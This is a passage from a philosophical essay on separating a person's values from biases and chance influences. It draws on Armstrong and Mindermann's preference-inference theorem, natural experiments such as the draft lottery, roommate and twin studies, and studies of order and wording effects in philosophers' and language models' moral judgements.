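The same reasoning applies to people, at least if their values can be better or worse by some standard beyond their present approval. Ruth's teachers aimed to make her grateful, so her gratitude should hardly reassure anyone. We would not expect someone with Bob's Christian upbringing to reject it, so his rejection deserves more weight. It would deserve less if he had moved to a city and rejected his upbringing merely because he wanted his new friends, who laughed at churchgoers, to like him.

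## Telling a bias from a value in temperament and upbringing

Bob might want to correct whatever his church did to his judgement and keep whatever it taught him to care about. The two are hard to tell apart because a single influence can affect both. Ana's cautious temperament may make her overestimate the chance of a rise in burglary, or mind a rise more than Bea would, or both. Evidence about burglary can correct an overestimate, but no crime figures can show that she is wrong to mind a rise as much as she does.

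Upbringing too can produce both values and biases. A child whose parents always put relatives first may come to care more about relatives, and she may also overestimate how often outsiders cheat them.

### A bet that Ana refuses

Suppose a stranger offers Ana a bet on a coin toss. She wins £100 on heads and loses £60 on tails. With a fair coin she would gain £20 on average, but she turns the bet down.

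Perhaps she thinks she will probably lose. Let q be her probability of losing. If she minds losing a pound exactly as much as she likes winning one, she will refuse when

60q > 100(1 − q)

which means that q is above 0.625. Anyone who believes this about a fair coin is mistaken, and a few hundred tosses should change her mind.

Or perhaps she agrees that the coin is fair, but losses matter more to her. If each pound lost counts λ times as much as each pound won, she will refuse when

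0.5 × 60λ > 0.5 × 100

which means that λ is above 1.67. Watching the coin land won't change this, and it may simply be what she cares about.

Her temperament could also do a little of each. The more likely she thinks she is to lose, the less extra weight on losses it takes to make her refuse:

| Ana's probability of losing | She refuses if a pound lost counts more than |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.67 pounds won |
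| 0.55 | 1.36 pounds won |
| 0.60 | 1.11 pounds won |
| 0.625 | 1.00 pound won |

Suppose Ana is offered a bet that would win her 100 or lose her 60. She believes her probability of losing is 0.6, and she gives losses 1.3 times the weight of gains. She compares a weighted expected loss of 46.8 with an expected gain of 40 and refuses. If we correct only her belief, to 0.5, she compares 39 with 50 and accepts. A woman with the same corrected belief but a weight of 2 would compare 60 with 50 and still refuse. So correcting the same false belief changes one cautious person's decision but not another's.

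A heavy weight on losses can also reflect a person's circumstances or a bias rather than a value. If the £60 is Ana's rent, losing it would do her more harm than winning £100 would do her good, so her refusal reflects her circumstances. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, among the biases that make people depart from rationality.

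Ana might come to agree with them about her own case. If she took the bet a hundred times with a fair coin, she would gain £2,000 on average, and the chance of ending up poorer would be less than 1 per cent. If she would happily accept all hundred bets as a package but refuses each one when it is offered alone, she has some reason to think that her aversion to a single loss is keeping her from getting what she wants. Brandt would ask whether the aversion fades as she thinks about this, and Christman whether she feels alienated from it. But we can't apply either test until we know whether she refuses because of the aversion or because of a false belief about the coin.

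### What her choices leave open

An observer could try to find out by offering Ana other bets. Suppose the stranger swaps the sides, so that she wins £100 on tails and loses £60 on heads. If she refused the first bet because she thought the coin favoured tails, she should accept this one. If she refuses both, that suspicion can't be the explanation. But a pessimist who expects to lose whichever side she takes would also refuse both, and so would someone who thinks the stranger cheats. The observer could then let Ana bring her own coin and toss it a hundred times before she decides. If she now accepts, we would naturally say that the evidence changed her belief, but that assumes she learns from evidence in the usual way and that handling the coin didn't just make her braver.

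Armstrong, who imagined the seven Armstrongs, and his co-author Sören Mindermann prove that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They divide a person into two parts. Her *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much she wants it. Her *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all her reasoning, including her biases and false beliefs. The two together produce her *policy* π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if

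p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer can't help. They then show that every possible reward function fits. Whatever R we choose, we can pair it with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Three of the pairs that fit any person are especially simple:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner just makes her do what she does.
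- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Refusing the bet is all that Ana wants on the second account and the last thing she wants on the third, yet both accounts predict everything she will ever do. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to act on her behalf without knowing which reward function is hers. The machine's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits Ana's behavior.

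Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't exclude such absurd accounts. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana produce her policy when combined, so a program for the pair can hardly be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines turn that shortest program into a program for any of the three pairs above, so those pairs are among the simplest explanations.

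Choosing the simplest explanation of Ana's behavior doesn't even settle whether she likes money. A sensible explanation combines a reward function, on which she likes money, with a planner, by which she pursues it with some mistakes. If we negate both, she dislikes money but systematically pursues what she dislikes. Her behavior is exactly the same, and the program for this second explanation is barely longer than the program for the first.

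The final step of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account would have to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claims about simplicity also depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the reasonable account is one character long. The theorem that every reward function fits doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

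Nobody believes the absurd accounts, and people often agree about what somebody else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and we can't get them from observation alone. This seems right, but the assumptions that exclude the absurd accounts may be too weak to explain Ana's refusal. If we assume that people want some things and mostly try to get them, we can rule out the first and third of the simple pairs. We can rule out the second if we also assume that people want things like money or safety, and don't just want to do whatever they happen to do. But Ana is trying to get what she wants whether she distrusts the coin or hates losing, so we still don't know why she refused.

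Armstrong and Mindermann give an example with the same structure. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. He can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her goal and her opinion of who will win are opposite in the two cases, but she makes the same move.

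If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we might see whether she worked out her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. We would still need to know that the part of the program labelled as an estimate of her chances really is one, which is hard to establish for a human brain. A simpler approach is to ask Ana how likely she thought she was to lose. Her answer is useful evidence if we assume that she knows her own opinion and reports it honestly, and that assumption is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

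### Assumptions that narrow the answer

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when economists infer what people want from what they do, they usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. On that assumption, Ana thinks the coin is fair, and her refusal shows that she weighs losses more than 1.67 times as heavily as gains. If the assumption is false, a model can fit her behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants and what she will do in new situations. Suppose she actually put the probability of losing at 0.6 and weighed losses 1.3 times as heavily as gains. The economist would predict that she would refuse the same bet on a coin she believed was fair, but she would accept it.

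Observing a person in different conditions can also help. The same paper reports a 2021 proof that if we observe someone in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, we can work out her rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also says that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that extra environments are one way to narrow them down. But this works only if we already know something about how she gets from her wants to her choices. Without that knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, any number of environments may not be enough.

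A common assumption of this kind is *noisy rationality*, on which people make random mistakes but choose an option more often the better it is for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning what to do. An observer who knows only that she will do about as well as possible in the long run can in general discover her favourite action in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. Assuming noisy rationality lets him put a limit on his error about all her preferences. But a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know exactly how good each option is, and the paper accepts that this doesn't reflect human limitations. The assumption fits Ana particularly badly if a cautious temperament pushes all her mistakes in the same direction.

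A more promising method is to study people's mistakes in tasks where we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that estimates drivers' skill from the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle, and other work that uses tasks with known goals to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions. We could similarly offer Ana a choice between £10 if the stranger's coin lands tails and £10 if she draws a marked card from a pack of ten. If she has no preference when six cards are marked, her probability of tails is 0.6. She can't lose money on either option, so her dislike of losses should not affect the result.

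We would still be assuming that she wants the £10, which is a safe assumption, and that she is as pessimistic about this choice as she was about the bet, which is a less safe one. Her pessimism may appear only when she has something to lose. In that case the card test would give 0.5, and we would wrongly attribute her whole refusal to a dislike of losses.

### Temperament and philosophical opinions

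Philosophers have long suspected that temperament affects more than how people bet. William James wrote in 1907 that philosophers give only impersonal reasons for their conclusions, but that their temperaments bias them more than any of their premises do.

In 2008, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely tested whether extraverts are more likely to be compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will* reports that their first experiment had only 58 undergraduates. Feltz and Cokely's *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (2019) combined 17 published and eight unpublished studies, with 2,811 participants. The average correlation was about 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.24), and it varied little between laboratories and countries.

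The effect is modest. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more extraverted half would also be in the more compatibilist half, compared with 44% of the less extraverted half. An extravert who learns of the correlation therefore has very little reason to think her view of free will would have been different if she had been shy. The test for publication bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

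The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.22, when the question described an emotionally charged act such as murder. When the question asked only in the abstract whether free will is compatible with determinism, the correlation fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps extraverts react differently to wrongdoers rather than holding a different theory of freedom. Even then, we would not know how temperament produces that reaction. An extravert might be readier to believe that the murderer could have stopped himself, or she might care more about holding people to account.

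In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson looked for such connections among professionals. They surveyed 314 philosophers, 264 of them professors, on 30 philosophical questions and took brief measures of their personality, mental health and experience. They compared each trait with 70 possible views and applied a strict correction, because with so many comparisons some correlations will look significant by chance. After the correction, none of the five main personality traits, including extraversion, correlated significantly with any view. Most of the predictions they had drawn from James and registered in advance also failed.

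These results hardly contradict Feltz and Cokely's. In a sample of 314, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant after Yaden and Anderson's correction. A true correlation of that size would therefore be significant only about half the time, and probably less often here, because they measured each personality trait with just two questions. They also asked philosophers which general view they held, and Feltz and Cokely found little or no effect when they asked abstract questions.

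Some other connections did survive. Philosophers who denied free will were less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.24) and had more symptoms of anxiety and depression (0.21). Those more interested in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes (0.22), and those who used psychedelic drugs were less likely to believe in objective moral truths (−0.21). The largest correlation, 0.63, was between having had a religious experience and believing in God.

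Yaden and Anderson warn that none of this shows what causes what. Low spirits may make a philosopher doubt that she has free will, or the doubt may lower her spirits. James, for instance, said that deciding to believe in free will had brought him out of a long depression. The religious experiences raise a further difficulty, because if they are evidence of God, as believers will say, they aren't an irrelevant influence.

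The role of thinking style is also unclear. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports two studies of 1,299 laypeople and philosophers. People who did better on a reflection test, which measures whether they check a tempting first answer, were more likely to be atheists and to accept harming one person to save several. But most of the links between reflection and philosophical views were no longer detectable after the analysis controlled for factors such as skill with numbers and a preference for open-minded thinking.

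### Which traits people call the real self

If behaviour can't separate a person's values from outside influences, whoever tries to tell them apart has to use some other criterion. Several experiments suggest that people use their own moral opinions.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe discusses a man named Pierpont, who has homosexual desires and disapproves of them because of what his church taught him. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, reports that members of the public tend to think the desires reveal who Pierpont really is, while most philosophers think the commitments he endorses do. Frankfurt would agree with the philosophers.

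In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe published experiments on how people make such judgements. In the first, 130 participants read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed for better or worse, such as a neglectful father who became a loving one, or the reverse. They then said whether the new behaviour came from his "true self", the deepest and most essential part of him, or from his "surface self", which the experimenters defined as the things he had learned from society or others. Anyone trying to separate Ana's own values from her upbringing would face nearly the same question. Participants were more likely to choose the true self when the man had improved. In the second experiment, with 201 participants, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics.

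Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans and confirmed both results. They measured the effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the effect accounts for:

| Finding | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Moral improvement seen as the true self (choice of answers) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
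| Moral improvement seen as the true self (rating scale) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Judgement follows the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect shrank, as effects from small studies often do, but it is still large. Surprisingly, the political effect grew, though Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale for it. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, considers the replication a success, but a reviewer whose comments he published noted that people who had just stated their politics might try to answer consistently with them. The reviewer doubted that this could explain such strong effects. The direction of the result seems secure, though its size may not be.

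*The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reports that liberals tend to attribute homosexual desires to a person's true self and conservatives don't, so the public's answer about Pierpont probably depends on who is in the sample. Whether participants attribute a trait to the true self seems to depend only on whether they think it good, not on whether it is a feeling or a belief. Even misanthropes believe that people are good deep down. Participants in Russia, Singapore and Colombia shared this belief, although *Nina Strohminger's response* reports that several critics doubt how far it holds across cultures.

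People usually judge themselves more kindly than others, but Strohminger and colleagues found no such difference in how people judge the true self. Letting Ana sort her own traits therefore doesn't solve the problem. If she is proud of her loyalty and ashamed of her caution, she will probably regard the loyalty as her own and blame the caution on her nerves.

### Sorting another person's influences

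The experiments and the theorem support each other. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the way an observer divides someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes also reflects the observer's culture and personality, and even how he was asked. They mention evidence that question order can change what people say about their own values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that people's moral opinions also affect their beliefs about what someone else values and whether he is happy.

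The experiments also help explain why most readers would want Yudkowsky to remove Fred's hatred of Steve and keep his belief about hatred, since they approve only of the belief. A machine that learned from these readers how to extrapolate people might learn the readers' morality and attribute it to Fred.

The readers may still be right about Fred. He might care more about being free of hatred than about killing Steve, and a bias can lead a reader to the right answer. The experiments also don't show that people have no values of their own. Participants read a few lines about a stranger and knew almost nothing about his other wishes, so they had little to go on besides their own views. Someone who had known Fred for twenty years might rely on their own views much less, but the experiments don't test this. When we know nothing else about a man, it may also be reasonable to assume that he would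 rather be a loving father than a neglectful one, since most men would.

Still, anyone sorting Ana's influences should check whether the result depends on who does the sorting. Suppose two panels read the same long account of her life, one made up of supporters of the burglary bill and the other of opponents. Both would probably agree that the false statistic and the order of the arguments are no part of her values. They might well disagree about her loyalty to kin, with supporters calling it her own and opponents saying her parents put it there. In that case, "own" mostly reflects whether the panel approves, and we should not treat either verdict as a discovery about Ana.

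The panels would do better to ask only whether Ana would take the bet after watching the stranger's coin land heads about half the time. People can try to predict this whether or not they admire cautious women, and then test their predictions by offering her the bet.

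## What experiments show about whether reflection removes these influences

An observer can offer Ana the bet and watch what she does, but nobody can rerun her childhood. Sometimes, though, a government or university randomly assigns large numbers of people to different experiences. The groups are then alike on average in other ways, so if their opinions differ years later, researchers can attribute the difference to that one event.

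### Draft numbers

In December 1969 the United States government drew birth dates at random to set the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. It drew 14 September first, so a man with that birthday was almost certain to be drafted unless he had an exemption. It eventually called numbers 1 to 195 out of 366. A birthday has no bearing on whether the war was just or which party deserved to govern.

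Four years before the draft lottery, a national survey asked high-school seniors about politics, and interviewers questioned them again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. In *Caught in the Draft*, Erikson and Stoker used these interviews to compare 260 men with different draft numbers. By 1973, men with low numbers were more opposed to the war than men with safe ones, more liberal, and more likely to vote Democratic. They were also more likely to have left the party they supported as teenagers, especially if they had been Republicans. According to Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance*, a man's lottery number influenced his political outlook more than his party loyalty in late childhood did. The threat of being drafted seems to have been enough to produce the effect, since military service doesn't explain it.

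Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, note that the lottery's effect on votes and on opinions of candidates had disappeared by 1980, and that its effect on ideology also faded. But differences in opinion about the Vietnam War persisted, and men who had left their party because of their draft number tended not to return to it.

The sample was small, and the effects appeared only among men heading for college. Not all other lottery studies found the same. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *Supplementary Material For “The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes”*, list one from 1971 in which students with safe numbers were more in favor of a rapid withdrawal. The long-term effects also look weaker in later data. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, surveyed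 men more than forty years after the lotteries and found that draft risk had no appreciable effect on a wide range of attitudes. A very large database of registered voters showed no difference in turnout or party registration.

Green and Hyman-Metzger's own study examines the racial attitudes of 1,204 white men born between 1950 and 1952, whom the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, interviewed between 1978 and 2021. Having their draft number called made these men 17 percentage points more likely to serve, and so to live and work alongside Black soldiers. Across 20 questions about race, the men whose numbers were called gave answers that were more favourable to Black people by 0.07 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). The estimated effect was 0.18 in 1978 and shrank by 0.0055 a year, which would bring it to zero around 2010.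 White men born in 1953, who got numbers but were not called up, showed no such effect. Green and Hyman-Metzger warn that the result could be chance, because it is not statistically significant after a correction for all 28 outcomes they had planned to examine.

The fading does not show that reflection removed the influence. A man whose 1980 vote no longer reflected his draft number may have thought the matter through, or he may have forgotten about the draft while a job, a marriage and two more elections changed his views. The original change may not have been a distortion either. Erikson and Stoker suggest that fear of the draft may have altered men's opinions directly or led them to find out more about the war. If they found out more, an irrelevant fact, their birthday, led them to relevant information, and the men with safe numbers may have been the ones who judged the war carelessly.

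### Roommates

Universities that assign roommates by lottery provide a gentler experiment. *Empathy or Antipathy?* (Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues, 2006) reports on 1,278 white students at an academically strong American state university who had let a computer choose their roommates. Thirty-five of them got at least one Black roommate. When the researchers questioned all the students again, one and a half to six and a half years after they arrived, these 35 supported affirmative action more strongly than students with white roommates, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average student with a Black roommate was more favourable than 63 to 69 per cent of those with white roommates.

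They also reported having about three more contacts a month with people from other ethnic groups, but not significantly more friendships. Most of the pairs had stopped living together long before, since only about 17 per cent of students lived with their first roommate after the first year.

A result that depends on 35 people could easily be an overestimate. Of eight who had initially agreed that universities should abolish affirmative action, five now disagreed, and the finding would look much weaker if two or three of them had answered differently. A plain comparison of the two groups' answers fell well short of significance (p = 0.35), and the effect became clear only when the researchers adjusted for students' housing preferences and earlier opinions. Boisjoly and colleagues seem right to call their results suggestive.

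The effect was smaller in a larger study of college roommates. *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology* (Strother, Piston and colleagues, 2020) found that students moved towards their roommates' politics during their first year. *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021) adds that the data cover more than 1,600 students at two universities, that only 24 per cent changed their position at all, and that the changes were minor.

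A student may learn from a roommate he has by chance, just as a pupil may owe her true beliefs about chemistry to the luck of having an excellent teacher. The white student may have learned things about his roommate's life that bear on affirmative action, or he may have wanted to get on with the person he lived with. Either could produce the same shift in his survey answers.

### Twins

Chance also gave Ana and Bea their genes. To estimate how much genes contribute to political differences, researchers usually compare identical with non-identical twins, both kinds having grown up together. Identical twins share all their genes, and non-identical twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from their genes. Let r₁ be the correlation between identical twins' attitudes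 and r₂ the correlation between non-identical twins'. The simplest method then divides the variation in attitudes like this:

genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared upbringing = 2r₂ − r₁

everything else = 1 − r₁

If the correlation is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, genes account for 40 per cent of the variation and shared upbringing for 20 per cent. The other 40 per cent comes from differences between twins in the same family, including measurement error.

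Hatemi and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic Influences on Political Ideologies*, combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and estimated that genetic differences explain roughly 40 per cent of the variation in ideology on average. They also searched for particular genetic variants linked to ideology, but none reached the usual standard of significance, as we would expect if thousands of variants each have a tiny effect.

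These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about upbringing. If people treat identical twins more alike than non-identical twins, and this alone adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the genetic share in the example above drops from 40 per cent to 30. But people also tend to marry someone with similar politics, which makes their non-identical twins more alike genetically than the method assumes and leads it to underestimate the genetic share.

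The figure also describes differences across a population. It doesn't mean that 40 per cent of Ana's opinion of the burglary bill comes from her genes, and it doesn't show whether reflection could lead her to abandon that opinion.

An earlier paper by Hatemi and colleagues, *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time* (2009), compared twins of different ages. The family's influence on attitudes grew through adolescence. Genetic influence appeared only in early adulthood, among people who had left their parents' home. So people do seem to shed some of the politics of the home they grew up in, but an equally accidental inherited disposition then begins to have more influence.

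### Philosophers and the order of cases

Unlike the conscripts, students and twins, moral philosophers do work that comes close to trying to free their judgments of irrelevant influences. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether this work helps. They gave short moral puzzles in varying orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In two of the best-known puzzles, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by shoving someone into its path. People tend to judge the two cases more alike when they read Push first.

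The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect but not as a means. This worries me more than the effect on judgments about single cases, because a philosopher who has adjusted her principles to fit her verdicts can't use those principles to discover that the verdicts depended on the order.

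In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. The scenarios included trolley cases and a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People are much more likely to choose the gamble when they read the same outcomes described as deaths, so that 400 people die under the first programme.

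Philosophers were as susceptible to wording and order as other academics were, and the delay did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among participants who already knew the problems, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the specific issue.

This is good evidence that a trained person who pauses to think will still be influenced by the order in which she met two cases. It is much weaker evidence about the reflection Yudkowsky had in mind, because the pause was short and in the middle of a questionnaire, and the participants had nobody to argue with. Training may also help a little with some biases. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and laypeople on five of them. Even the ethicists showed some of the biases, but they had a slight advantage in a few cases.

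Longer discussion can change people's views. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five political issues, and questioned a comparison group that stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats at the meeting moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. They may have shed some of what their families and neighbours had taught them about politics, or they may have acquired a new influence in common, since they all had the same briefing materials and spent the weekend in the same friendly company.

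Another possible test is to study specialists who have spent decades on one question. Helen De Cruz surveyed academic philosophers of religion about how their upbringing and education had influenced their work. She concluded that such factors definitely influence their views and, more tentatively, that this should worry them. Her survey was qualitative, so it can't measure how large the influence is, and the philosophers could only guess what they would have believed after a different childhood.

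A survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers found that over 70 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards theism, compared with about 15 per cent of philosophers in general. Long study of the arguments may reveal their strength, or religious students may be more likely to choose the subject. Cohen could rule out that kind of self-selection in his own case, but it is harder to rule out here because few people take up the philosophy of religion without a prior interest in religion.

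### Marcello's objection

Defenders of CEV can reply that all these people reflected too briefly or with too little information. But more time would not obviously remove a doubt that a commenter named Marcello raised in 2008, during Yudkowsky's series of posts on metaethics. People can't take in every argument at once, so the order in which they meet arguments, and their mood at the time, may determine which ones they come to trust. What they trust early on then affects how they receive the rest. If small accidents grow in this way, there may be no single answer to what a person would conclude after hearing everything.

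A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how this could happen. Ana starts with one argument for the bill that she trusts and one against. She then comes to trust new arguments one at a time, and the probability that the next one favours the bill equals the share of her trusted arguments that already do. In any single run this share settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Her expected final share is 67 per cent if the first new argument she trusts is for the bill and 33 per cent if it is against, however many arguments follow.

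Now suppose she judges each argument on its merits, with a 60 per cent chance of siding with the bill each time, whatever she has trusted before. The two processes respond very differently to longer reflection:

| Arguments heard | Spread of final shares if early trust feeds on itself | Spread if she judges each argument separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 29 points | 0.5 points |

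The spread is the standard deviation across many runs, in percentage points. In both cases Ana ends up with a settled opinion and many arguments she trusts, and she couldn't tell by introspection which kind of reasoner she was.

Yudkowsky answered Marcello that a machine should act only where the extrapolations agree. That is safe, but it may leave the machine with little to do if people are more like the first Ana than the second. A later contributor to LessWrong was less cautious. He imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful person living together comfortably and debating until a large majority agreed on a plan. He granted that slightly different versions of this procedure might produce very different plans, but said he would be happy with one of them chosen at random. This is reasonable if all the likely plans are good, but it gives up the idea that the result is what the person really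 wanted, since another version of the procedure could have produced a different plan.

### Rerunning a deliberation

A simulated person, unlike a real one, could reflect twice from the same starting point. Suppose we had a program that could deliberate about the burglary bill as Ana would, making some random choices that depend on a number called the seed. An experimenter would first run the deliberation many times with the same evidence and arguments, changing only the seed, to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. The experimenter would then change one other thing at a time, such as the order of the arguments or Ana's mood, temperament or upbringing, and run each version with many seeds.

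In the invented results below, each version has 100 runs, and each run ends with a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly Ana supports the bill. Within each version, differences in seed alone give the scores a standard deviation of 6 points.

| What the experimenter changes | Average score in each version | Gap | Spread of all 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 55 and 55 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Mood (cheerful or gloomy) | 56 and 54 | 2 | 6.1 |
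| Order (argument for or against comes first) | 58 and 52 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Temperament (cautious or bold) | 64 and 46 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Upbringing (kin first or everyone equal) | 70 and 40 | 30 | 16.2 |

The last column combines the seeds with the change:

spread² = 6² + (gap ÷ 2)²

With 100 runs of each version, seeds alone would produce a gap of more than about 1.7 points between the averages only one time in twenty. So mood probably has an effect here, but a tiny one. Changing the order moves the average by one standard deviation of the chance variation, and changing the upbringing moves it five times as far.

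To test whether reflection removes these influences, the experimenter has to repeat the experiment with longer deliberations. Suppose the table shows the results after an hour's thought, and that after a simulated year of thought the order gap has fallen from 6 to 1, but the upbringing gap only from 30 to 28. A gap of 1 could be chance, so she could say that she no longer detects an effect of order, and that a year's thought has barely reduced the effect of upbringing.

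Averages can hide unstable verdicts. If half the runs end near 10 and half near 90 whichever argument comes first, the order gap is zero, but the verdicts vary widely between runs. A wide spread from seeds alone would support Marcello as much as a large order gap would, so the experimenter should look at the whole distribution as well as the ratio between a gap and the chance spread.

Upbringing is also hard to change by itself, because it affects beliefs about strangers as well as loyalty to kin. The experimenter should give both versions of Ana the same information about strangers, then ask each whether she supports the bill and how much she expects burglary to fall. If they expect the same fall but still disagree about the bill, they probably care about different things. Even then, the simulation may be inaccurate. A program trained on text saying that cautious people favour long prison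 sentences may produce a large gap between temperaments because it reproduces that stereotype.

### What language models have shown so far

Large language models, which produce text and can play a character on request, are the closest thing today to such a program. Researchers have tested how stable these models' moral judgments are, but mostly with single questions.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. When following a moral rule conflicted with bringing about the best outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second experiment with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, but the human participants did not. A model with this bias might say no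 both when asked whether parliament should pass the burglary bill and when asked whether parliament should reject it.

The researchers found the same biases in everyday dilemmas they adapted from Reddit posts. They then compared models with and without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source. So the result is no evidence that human reflection has the same weakness. But it is a reason to test any model before using it as a stand-in for Ana, because the model's own bias would affect every run and comparing seeds would not reveal it.

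Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements*, re-examined earlier work on what models prefer in moral dilemmas. They found that a change as trivial as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers. They concluded that the earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold.

*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, studies something closer to deliberation. They had three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels from Reddit. When the models answered at the same time and then saw one another's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. But when the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 and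 Gemini tended to agree with whoever had spoken before them, so the order of speakers strongly affected their verdicts. The first format alone might therefore have suggested that GPT-4.1 was immune to influence.

None of these three studies tests long reflection. The models gave one answer or took part in a short exchange, and newer models have since replaced them. The results don't show whether a model that changes its answer with the labels would still do so after working through a thousand arguments and checking its own consistency. An easy first test would be to run the same debates for ten times as long, with the speakers in every possible order.

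### Why a gap doesn't show who is mistaken

Suppose the order effect did survive long reflection, so that 65 per cent of the simulated Anas end up supporting the bill when the argument for it comes first, and 35 per cent when the argument against it comes first. If parliament ought to pass the bill, 65 per cent of the runs that began with the argument against it reached the wrong verdict. If parliament ought to reject it, 65 per cent of the runs that began with the argument for it did. Assuming there is a right verdict, the experiment would show that the procedure is unreliable. It wouldn't show which runs to believe, because the figures would be the same whichever verdict was right. Pooling the two orders doesn't help, because the pooled runs divide evenly.

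The natural experiments have the same limit, because their comparison groups could have been influenced too. We tend to think of the men with safe draft numbers as the normal case, though their safety was also an influence and may have made the war easier to support. Similarly, the students with white roommates may have been influenced by those roommates.

Agreement among the runs would not prove them right either. If every version of Ana reached the same verdict whatever her mood, upbringing or seed, the experimenter would know only that those changes made no difference. The runs could still share a bias that the experimenter never varied, as most of the models in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments shared a preference for "no".

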